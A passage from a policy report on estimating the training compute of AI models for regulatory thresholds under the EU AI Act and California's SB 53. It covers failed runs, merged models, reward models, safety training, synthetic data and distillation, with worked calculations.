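The two methods agree less well on Meta's smaller models. The table adds two more Llama 3.1 models, assuming 15 trillion training tokens for each, and the two Llama 3.2 models listed in Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for the smaller one. The card lists "up to" 9 trillion training tokens. All the hardware-based estimates assume 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

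| Model | H100-hours | 6ND (FLOP) | Hardware-based estimate (FLOP) | Utilisation implied by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 5% |

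The implied utilisation is steadily lower for smaller models. Epoch AI expected the opposite, because a small model moves less data between chips. Attention explains some of the difference, since it makes up a larger share of the computation in narrower models. Meta's chip-hours may also include work outside pre-training, and spreading a small model over many chips may leave each chip underused. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

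Llama 3.1 70B has as many parameters as the example model has active parameters. An outsider who knew only its chip-hours would estimate its training compute at almost exactly the European threshold, whereas 6ND gives less than two-thirds of that amount.

### How far the methods disagree, and whether to average them

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R², a measure of how closely one set of estimates follows the other, was 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit).

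The high R² does not guarantee that the two methods agree closely on individual models, because if the models range from small to very large, the methods can rank them in nearly the same order while differing by a factor of two on many of them. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, whether the error falls within the Commission's margin, which is 30 per cent of the reported figure, can depend on which estimate the provider reports. If it reports the higher estimate and the lower one is right, the error is 29 per cent, just within the margin, but in the reverse case the error is 40 per cent.

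Erben and colleagues want providers to calculate both estimates and regulators to use an average, partly because a large gap can be a sign of misreporting. Their report specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product) in the main text but the harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum) in the annex. The inconsistency hardly matters at the average gap, a factor of 1.4, where the geometric mean is 18 per cent above the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 17 per cent above it. With a tenfold gap, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times.

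However, averaging is a poor way to handle a gap that size, which usually means that one of the inputs is wrong. An average keeps half the error, whereas the provider can use its own records to find the cause. If the provider measured utilisation as MFU, there will be little gap to average. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and lets providers choose either method.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about a model's design. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture-based formula more precise and often preferable. The Forum has the stronger case for the pre-training of a language model, because the developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens almost exactly, and Meta's models show how unreliable an assumed utilisation can be.

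The hardware method is more useful when operations are hard to count, as in some image models, or when training includes a complicated search. It covers everything the chips do, but can't separate out work that the rules exclude, and it misses computation on another company's chips.

### The Commission's Model H

The largest of the Commission's eight estimates for small models is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for Model H, a language model with one billion parameters. The Commission took the training time of 370,000 GPU-hours on 80-gigabyte H100s from the model card and assumed 50 per cent utilisation. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B gives the same hours on the same chip, so Model H is almost certainly that model.

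The card gives 1.23 billion parameters. They all count, because the model uses its embedding table for output as well as input. With 9 trillion tokens, 6ND gives:

C = 6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The Commission's figure is about ten times higher. The simple formula would give that figure only if Meta had trained the model on 88 trillion tokens.

Nearly all the gap comes from the utilisation figure. The Commission carried over 50 per cent from Model B, an image model trained on older chips, whereas Meta's hours and tokens imply about 5 per cent. Attention explains a little of the difference. If the model's hidden dimension is about 2,000 and Meta used the same mix of input lengths as for Llama 3.1 405B, attention would add roughly 40 to 60 per cent to 6ND. That would bring the total close to 10^23 FLOP but still leave utilisation at 7 or 8 per cent.

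Some of the hours probably went on work that 6ND doesn't count. Meta made the model by pruning, which means removing weights from a larger model, and then trained it to match the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The card lists 86,000 hours for generating those probabilities, separate from the training hours. Even at full 16-bit speed, running the 70B model over all 9 trillion tokens would take about four times that long. Meta may have used the 70B model on only part of the data, or the 370,000 hours may include some of this work.

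The Commission used Model H to justify the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the corrected estimate puts the model close to the threshold instead of far above it. Model B is also doubtful support, because its estimate exceeds 10^23 FLOP only if its chips achieved at least 46 per cent utilisation. The case for the threshold therefore rests mainly on Models C to G, whose estimates range from 1.3 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP based on parameters and tokens.

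## Which computation counts, including failed runs and merged models

Both methods estimate the compute of whatever work the developer decides to include. Until recently, that decision made little difference to the total. In a joint article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter say that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. At those shares, the example model's total would be between 7.6 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold even if all other training compute were counted. If pre-training were only half of the total, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25, and whether the model passed the threshold would depend on how much of the other half had to be counted.

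Pre-training's share of training compute is falling. The article estimates that compute for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, is growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Those figures date from 2025, and reasoning training can't keep growing that fast once it takes up much of a developer's budget. But Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training already accounted for about a fifth of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

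### Four sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in 2024 to help developers report comparable figures. The Forum gives no single test, but its reasoning is generally that computation counts if it adds something to the final model. Developers can therefore leave out discarded versions and recalculated forward passes. They can also make approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, developers need to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

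In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue instead that developers should count all the computation they spend on developing a model, including work that the final model didn't strictly need. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move computation into exempt activities, and they criticise the Forum's exclusions as loopholes. Under their rule, full recomputation of the forward pass would count, and that alone would take the example model past the European threshold.

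Their seven principles would exempt open resources that a developer obtains free from others and work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could estimate what they can't measure, but would have to itemise their reports. The principles also include regular updates to the rules and separate thresholds for cost and compute, because machine-generated data takes a lot of computation but little money, while human-written data is expensive but takes almost no computation.

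Erben and colleagues wrote their rules for the EU AI Act, although their report does not represent the Commission's position. They would count all computation that directly updates the final model's weights. In doubtful cases, they would also count computation that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state, so that they would be of little use for training another model.

They would require both estimates but let the developer skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They reached 20 per cent by rounding up the typical gap between either estimate and the average of the two. An allowance of that size matters only near a threshold. If a developer tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and left out 20 per cent of the total, the true figure would be 1.06 × 10^25, and a model above the European threshold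 would appear to be below it.

Of the four, only the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) come from a regulator. The Commission tells providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It lists several kinds of computation they can leave out, and warns that the list may change.

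The list doesn't seem to have been revised so far. In late August 2026, the European Commission still had the July 2025 guidelines on its website. A Mondaq legal update dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025, since the day and month are correct.

The table compares the four sets of rules. Some entries are inferences from the general tests, because none of the four covers every case by name.

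| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, for the 10^25 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs | Leave out | Count | Leave out | Leave out (inferred) |
| Evaluations | No rule | Count, unless only for safety | Leave out (inferred) | Leave out |
| Training a reward model | No rule | Count (inferred) | Usually leave out | Leave out |
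| Models merged into one | Count all, if the developer then trains them together | Count, except open models from others (inferred) | Depends on the type of merger | Count all |
| Training only for safety | No rule | Leave out, with a justification | Count | Count (inferred) |
| Small items | May ignore up to 5 per cent | May estimate | May ignore up to 20 per cent | No cut-off, but a 30 per cent error margin |

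### The Commission's two definitions

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute, which includes everything covered by the general rule on capabilities.

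Pre-training, fine-tuning and the weight updates in reinforcement learning count under both definitions. The wider definition also counts work that contributes to training without changing weights, such as generating data that is not publicly available. A provider can use the narrower definition to compare its model with the 10^23 threshold, and needs the wider one only if the model could come near 10^25. The example model's provider needs the wider definition because pre-training alone has used three-quarters of 10^25.

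The wording of California's SB 53 and its counterparts in other states is closer to the narrower definition because it mentions only the original training run and later changes to the model.

### Failed runs and experiments

Developers often run many small experiments before a large run, and large runs sometimes fail. The Commission lets providers leave out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, and failed experiments in generating data.

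The Commission does not mention abandoned pre-training runs, but the same reasoning should apply to them. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from random weights, only what the engineers learned carries over to the new model. The Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, which may follow "smaller experimental training runs". An abandoned full-scale run is a less obvious case than a small experiment, so a provider that leaves one out of its count should record why.

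The example model's developer abandoned its first pre-training run after 3 trillion tokens and restarted from scratch. At 420 billion operations per token, the abandoned run used 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider leaves this out, so the total stays at 7.56 × 10^24. Including it would raise the total to 8.82 × 10^24 and close just over half of the remaining gap to the threshold.

A run that resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, needs different treatment. Suppose training had gone wrong at 3 trillion tokens, and the provider had returned to a checkpoint saved at 2.5 trillion and continued from there to 18 trillion. The provider would have to count the first 2.5 trillion tokens because they affected the final weights. It could leave out only the half-trillion tokens between the checkpoint and the failure, which took 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

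Resumed runs can make a compute estimate too high or too low. The chips would have processed 18.5 trillion tokens, so an estimate from total chip-hours would be about 3 per cent too high. If the developer instead used the resumed job's log, it would count only 15.5 trillion tokens, and its estimate would be 14 per cent too low.

The word "only" in the Commission's exclusion matters if a developer reuses anything from an abandoned run. If the example model's developer averaged the abandoned weights into the final model, those weights would contribute to it directly, so the 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP would count.

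The exclusion is less clear when software, rather than a person, uses the results of experiments. A program might run hundreds of small experiments, choose the best settings and start the main run without anyone studying the results. Read literally, the exclusion would not cover those experiments, although they contribute no more to the final weights than experiments that people run by hand. The Commission probably did not intend that distinction, but a clarification would be useful because AI systems increasingly do this kind of research.

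Choosing among finished models raises a similar problem. A developer could train four full versions of the example model with different settings, spend 3.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and release the best one. Under the Forum's rule, it would report 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP. When a provider generates training data and discards the worst of it, the Commission counts the discarded data too, because the provider had to generate all of it to find the best. By the same reasoning, all four models would count, but the guidelines do not apply this reasoning to whole models. A provider in this position may want to ask the AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training.

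### Whether failed runs should count

Casper and colleagues would count the failed run and all four versions. They point out that developers train, test and retrain until a model meets their specifications, and that the discarded versions are integral to this process even if the final model does not descend from them. A developer could also exploit a narrow rule, for example by using most of its compute to find the best data and settings and reporting only the relatively small final run.

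The Frontier Model Forum replies that nothing from a discarded branch is explicitly included in the final model. Erben and colleagues compare experiments to earlier published research, which every developer uses but nobody counts toward a model's training compute. They think such work advances the field more than it improves any one model.

The reply is more convincing if the purpose of the threshold is to identify capable models. If two developers train identical models and one of them needs three attempts, counting the failures would make its reported compute three times the other's. Experiments also inform several later models, so a regulator would need a rule for dividing the experiments' compute among those models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable because companies never carry out research projects in complete isolation.

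The proposal for itemised reports is useful even without its rule on what to count. A provider could list each abandoned run, the compute it used and why it was stopped, without adding that compute to the total. An inspector could then check whether a supposedly failed run had supplied weights or data to the released model. The list would also help explain why the chips ran for more hours than the reported total requires.

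### Evaluations and reward models

The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, from the compute count if they are purely diagnostic. The exclusion no longer applies once the results are used in training. For example, if a developer grades a model's answers in a test and then trains the model on the best ones, generating those answers is no longer purely diagnostic.

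For most developers, evaluation takes little compute because it needs only forward passes. Running the example model on a trillion tokens of tests, a very large programme, would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of pre-training.

Casper and colleagues would count the compute used for ordinary evaluations but exempt tests for dangers such as national security risks. A developer would then have to split its tests by purpose, which seems like a lot of work for such a small amount of compute.

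Excluding the compute used to train reward models is harder to justify. These are separate models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission lets providers leave out this compute, along with the compute used to train other auxiliary models. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the scores directly affects what the main model learns, and that a laboratory may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

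Erben and colleagues defend a similar exclusion because nobody knows how to convert the compute spent on an auxiliary model into an improvement in the main one. They would count the compute used to run an auxiliary model if its output is specific to the model in training, but not the compute used to train the auxiliary model. However, they would count the training of both models in a pair that train against each other, where each improves the other and the developer can't sensibly separate them.

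They test their rules on Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Several models wrote the answers, and another model graded them. A frozen copy of Tülu, the reference model, then calculated the probability of each answer, and the training software compared these probabilities with those from the model being trained.

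The graded answers could help train any other model, so Erben and colleagues leave out the work of producing them. The reference model's probabilities are useful only for training this one, so calculating them counts. That takes one forward pass, or two operations per weight, in addition to the usual six:

C = 8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) = 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about one eighty-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP they give for training the original model, but the model's average test score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Because methods that use so little compute can noticeably improve a model, Erben and colleagues want regulators to be able to ask about items below their 20 per cent limit.

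The Commission's exclusion applies to auxiliary models "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to cover a model that acts as its own judge. But the guidelines also require providers to count any compute that directly updates the released model, so the two rules seem to conflict when a developer trains a model to judge better and then releases the same weights. A cautious provider would count the compute used for that training.

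### Merged models

A developer can combine trained models in several ways. It can average their weights to produce one model of the same size, or keep each model's weights as a separate group inside a mixture-of-experts model. It can also leave the models separate and use a program to send each question to the most suitable one.

Under the Commission's rule for combined weights, the provider adds up the compute used to train all of them. The same rule applies when a developer starts a new model from existing weights. The Commission has no rule for adding up the compute of models that remain separate, and Erben and colleagues advise against doing so because a group of models can do little that the best member for each task can't do alone.

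Erben and colleagues divide averaging into two cases. A developer may average checkpoints from a single run, which often makes the model more reliable on new data. Each checkpoint already includes the training of the one before, so the total is the compute for the run. Or the developer may take a base model, train copies of it on different data, and average the copies. The total is then the compute for the base model, counted once, plus the compute used to train each copy.

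Suppose the example model's developer trained two copies of it for another trillion tokens each, one on computer code and one on medical texts, and then averaged their weights. Each copy would take another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 7.56 × 10^24 + 2 × 4.2 × 10^23 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the full compute of both copies would count the base model's training twice and give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't mention shared bases, but the natural reading is to count the base model's training once, because the developer performed those operations only once.

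For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute of the largest one. Their example is ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. The table compares their rules with the Commission's for that case and for ten models that share a base of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and each have a further 10^24 FLOP of separate training. It leaves out any training after the models are combined, which both sets of rules would add.

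| How the developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averages ten models with no shared base | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Averages ten models with a shared base | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models with no shared base | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models with a shared base | 1.9 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

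The Commission's rule and the largest-model rule differ by a factor of ten on a mixture-of-experts model built from ten unrelated models. If the ten models were smaller and had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission's rule would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest-model rule would give 2 × 10^24. That difference could decide whether the European presumption of systemic risk applies.

Erben and colleagues argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have, so the sum of their compute overstates how capable the result is. They also warn that a strict rule could discourage merging, a useful technique that some developers routinely apply to parallel branches of training. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of this and chose the largest-model rule because it is practical.

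Erben and colleagues' argument doesn't justify different rules for averaging and mixtures of experts. A mixture-of-experts model initially keeps all ten sets of weights, while averaging compresses them into one, so if either method deserves the lower figure, it is averaging. They also add up the compute when a developer joins separately trained text and image models, even though this too reuses existing abilities. The Commission's rule probably overstates the capabilities of some merged models, but it is consistent and harder to exploit.

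The Frontier Model Forum instead treats combined models as one model, and counts all their compute, if the developer trains them together, even briefly. A chat model with a separately trained safety filter remains two models. This rule does not cover a developer that averages several models and does no training afterwards.

Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train models that a developer downloads free from others, because the origins of these models are often hard to trace and anyone could start from the same point. They suggest that a developer should still have to count the compute for any model it recently released itself, for instance in the previous six months. Otherwise, it could publish a half-trained model, download it again and report only the second half of the training.

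### Later training by the same provider

The recital on cumulative compute refers to activities before deployment, but the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring compute after release. It treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the provider of the example model released it at 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP and then trained it on another 5.8 trillion tokens, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

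SB 53 also adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run and later used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning would cross the California threshold during the second stage.

The guidelines are less clear about parallel versions of a model. Suppose the example model's provider made five versions for different customers and spent 6 × 10^23 FLOP on each. Counted separately, no version would exceed 8.16 × 10^24 FLOP, but the base model and all five versions together would total 1.06 × 10^25. The Commission treats the versions as one model under its lifecycle rules, which might suggest adding up their compute. Its general rule suggests counting them separately, because training one version contributes nothing to the capabilities of another. Separate counting makes more sense unless the provider later merges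 the versions.

### Models modified by somebody else

Many companies fine-tune models they did not develop. The Commission did not want every such company to take on a provider's duties, so its guidelines set an indicative limit. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the example model's original total were just its pre-training compute, the limit would be 2.52 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that trained all the active weights would reach it after 6 trillion tokens, a third of the original 18 trillion. The limit therefore roughly caps the amount of new data. The Commission made the limit relative because the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model.

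If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. For the example model, this fallback would cut the limit from 6 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. The fallback is stricter than the main rule for any original that exceeds its threshold, so the company has reason to ask the original provider for the figure or estimate it from the published parameter and token counts.

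The new provider's duties cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to as well, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

It may be unclear who made the modification when a provider lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, so the original provider would usually count as having made the modification.

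The one-third limit is high. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify the model without becoming its provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

Smaller modifications can still change a model a great deal. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent, although it also used more computation on each answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the base model's compute and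 raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. An outside company that made either modification to another company's model would have stayed below the one-third limit.

The rule also fits poorly with the Commission's rule on existing weights. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The compute used to train the original weights counts, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the company has added only 24 per cent of the original compute, so it is not the provider of the modified model, and the original developer is not responsible for the change. On this reading, nobody has to notify the Commission.

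SB 53 has no one-third rule. Casper and colleagues note that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have addressed the problem by setting a second threshold for further work on a model it already covered. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024.

### Training for safety

Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude the compute used for work that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. If this compute counted, a developer just below a threshold might do less of that work. Because companies can present ordinary improvements as safety work, developers would have to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor could check. They would also have to show that the work did not make the model more capable.

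Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because safety methods often also improve a model's abilities, and the two effects are hard to separate. For example, a developer may use the same batch of examples to teach a model to answer medical questions well and to refuse dangerous ones. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption, and safety training counts because it updates the weights.

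Casper and colleagues are right that counting safety training gives developers an incentive to skip it, but the incentive is very weak at present. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens of refusals would take 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or less than 0.01 per cent of its pre-training compute. A hundred times as many tokens would add only 0.6 per cent. A developer would save almost no compute by skipping this training, whereas an exemption would require auditors to judge the purpose of each piece of training. The case for an exemption would be stronger if developers began to devote a large part of their reinforcement learning to safety alone.

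## Synthetic data and distillation

The developer of the example model used an existing language model with 200 billion active parameters to generate 4 trillion tokens of text. It discarded all but the best 1 trillion, which are part of the example model's 18 trillion training tokens. The 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP calculated so far includes the compute for training on the kept tokens but not the compute for generating the 4 trillion.

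### The cost of generating text

Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data requires compute to train the generator, to run it to produce the data, and to train the new model on that data. With text written by people, a developer needs compute only to train the new model.

Running the generator takes only forward passes, so each token takes about two operations per active parameter:

C = 2 × (generator's active parameters) × (tokens processed)

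C = 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the kept text took 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate all the text. Pre-training and generation total 9.16 × 10^24 FLOP if the provider counts all the generated text, and 7.96 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the kept text.

The tokens processed include the prompts, because the generator runs a forward pass over them too. The example model's developer used prompts short enough to ignore. If it had used the generator to rewrite existing documents, the generator would have processed about as many prompt tokens as it generated. Generation would then have taken 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

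| Cost | Example model | European Commission, for the 10^25 test | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, if its developer used 20 trillion tokens | Leave out (inferred) | Leave out |
| Generating the text | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Count, unless the data is public | Leave out, if other models could use the data |
| Training on the kept text | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, already in the pre-training total | Count | Count |

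Training the generator uses by far the most compute, but there is a good reason to exclude it. If it counted, any model, however small, would exceed 10^25 FLOP after training on even one page of this generator's text, and the threshold would no longer separate powerful models from weak ones.

For the example model, generating a token takes about as much compute as training on it (400 billion operations compared with 420 billion), before allowing for discarded text. For small models, generation can take far more compute than training. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but if the same generator produced half of those tokens, generating them would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times as much. The model would still be below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, because the Commission's narrower definition applies to that threshold and excludes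 generation, which doesn't update any weights.

Few developers have published enough to show how much compute they use to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that it was about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and calls this a relatively extreme case. The example model's generation compute equals 21 per cent of its pre-training compute.

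### Discarded text, failed experiments and filtering

The Commission tells providers to count the compute used to generate data that is not publicly accessible, including any samples they discard. It gives the case of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, which has to count the compute for all 100. The example model's provider therefore adds the full 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings its total to 9.16 × 10^24 FLOP, 8.4 × 10^23 below the threshold.

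Erben and colleagues object that the amount of compute per sample is not consistent. One developer may keep the best of 10 generated answers and another the best of 100, so similar datasets can differ tenfold in the compute used to produce them. An outsider who has only the finished dataset would struggle to estimate this compute, but the developer can do so by multiplying the generator's size by the number of tokens in its own logs. Stricter selection also tends to produce better data, so the extra compute is relevant to the model's capabilities.

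The Commission exempts failed experiments in data generation but not discarded samples, and the two are hard to distinguish. Suppose the example model's developer had generated its 4 trillion tokens in four equal batches and used only one. It could call the other three failed experiments and report 4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^24.

The Commission's reasoning suggests looking at how the developer chose the batch. If the developer ran the same process four times and picked the best result, it needed all four batches, and all four should count. If the first three batches were unusable and engineers redesigned the process after studying them, the exemption should apply to those three. A provider that relies on the exemption should record what went wrong with each batch and what it changed.

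Developers also use models to grade and filter training data. The Commission doesn't mention this practice, but its general rule on capabilities seems to cover it, since better filtering makes a better model. Erben and colleagues, however, exclude data preprocessing. The compute required depends mainly on the size of the grader. A model with 10 billion active parameters could grade all 4 trillion generated tokens using 8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1 per cent of the example model's pre-training compute. Grading all 18 trillion training tokens with the 200-billion-parameter generator would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as pre-training.

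Epoch AI gives another example that is hard to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and scoring guides. Generating these environments takes forward passes and improves the final model, so a provider should probably count that compute, even though the environments are not text samples in the usual sense.

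### Whether reusable data should count

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute if the data could be used to train other models. They regard generating such data as closer to compiling a dataset than to training. A developer can store the data for years and use it for several models, and an auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model produced them.

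Reusing synthetic data across models is not, on its own, a convincing reason to count less of the compute used to generate it. If the example model's developer trained five models on the same synthetic text, the Commission's rule would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to each model's total, although the text was generated only once. This is reasonable because the threshold applies to each model separately, and each model benefited from all the text. Similarly, if five models start from the same existing weights, the Commission includes the compute behind those weights in each model's total. Dividing the generation compute among the models would also be easy to exploit, because a developer could train a few cheap models on the data to reduce the share assigned to the model it cared about.

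Auditing is a more serious problem, but mainly for data that a developer did not generate. A developer can record the compute used to generate its own data with the dataset and carry that figure over to every model trained on the dataset.

Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning used only about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training, so a measure that doesn't account for how the data was made leaves out much of what produced the improvement.

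Recital 111 also weighs against the exclusion because, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, it names synthetic data generation. The Commission could hardly have adopted their proposal without contradicting the recital.

The American state laws have no such wording. They start from the original training run, and Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list synthetic data generation among the things companies do before the final training run. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 for generating private data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the European rules but 9 × 10^25 under the most natural reading of the state laws, which is below their threshold. The Frontier Model Forum gives no rule on synthetic data, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its own estimates of training compute.

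### Public data and purchased data

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This reason makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web and can't know which pages came from an AI model, but much less sense for one that generated the data itself and still has the logs.

As written, the exemption applies to both. If the example model's developer published its 1 trillion kept tokens, its total could fall from 9.16 × 10^24 to 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP with no change to the model. It is unclear whether the exemption would also cover the 3 trillion discarded tokens if they stayed private. If not, the total would fall only to 8.76 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission also doesn't specify when the data must become public or how long it must stay public.

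Near the threshold, publishing data could change a model's legal status. If the developer had generated 6.5 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, its total would have been 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and publishing the data could have brought it back below 10^25. Competitors could train on the published text, so few developers are likely to give away their best data for this reason alone. The Commission could still remove the incentive by limiting the exemption to data that the provider neither generated nor paid someone else to generate.

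A developer might buy synthetic data instead of generating it. Erben and colleagues argue that regulators should treat bought and home-made data equally by excluding both. The Commission's rule also treats them equally in principle, but it counts private data regardless of who generated it, so a developer can't reduce its total by paying a supplier to generate the data.

The buyer may not know how much compute the supplier used. If the example model's developer had bought its 1 trillion tokens and knew the generator's size but not how much text the supplier had discarded, it might count 4 × 10^23 FLOP and miss the other 1.2 × 10^24. Buyers should therefore require suppliers to state the total generation compute in the contract, which suppliers can do without revealing their prompts or methods. If regulators accept "unknown" as an answer, developers will have a reason to buy data instead of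 making it.

### Data from another company's closed model

A developer can also pay to use another company's model online and train on its answers. The developer then knows how many tokens it sent and received, including those it later discarded, but often not the model's size. It can't estimate the compute used to generate the answers from chip records either, because the chips belong to the other company.

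The provider can still work out how large the generator would have to be to push the model over the threshold. The example model's pre-training falls 2.44 × 10^24 FLOP short of the 10^25 threshold. Dividing that by two operations per active parameter for each of 4 trillion tokens gives 305 billion active parameters. If the provider has good evidence that the generator is much smaller than that, generating the text won't take the model past the threshold.

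Without such evidence, the provider has to use a range. A generator with 100 billion active parameters would give a total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and one with 400 billion would give 1.08 × 10^25. The Commission accepts a best estimate but expects providers to document their assumptions, so the provider should record this range and its reasons for choosing a figure within it. Outsiders have the same difficulty with phi-4, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and the 25 per cent estimate must therefore depend on an assumption about it.

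Erben and colleagues argue that counting the compute behind synthetic data would be impractical, citing UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers made with 17 models, many of them closed. But UltraFeedback is publicly available, so the Commission's exemption already covers it. A private dataset made in the same way would be a much better example.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Some people use the word for any training on a teacher's output, including ordinary synthetic text. In the narrower sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, both models calculate a probability for every token that could come next, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually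 came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student can learn more from the same text.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

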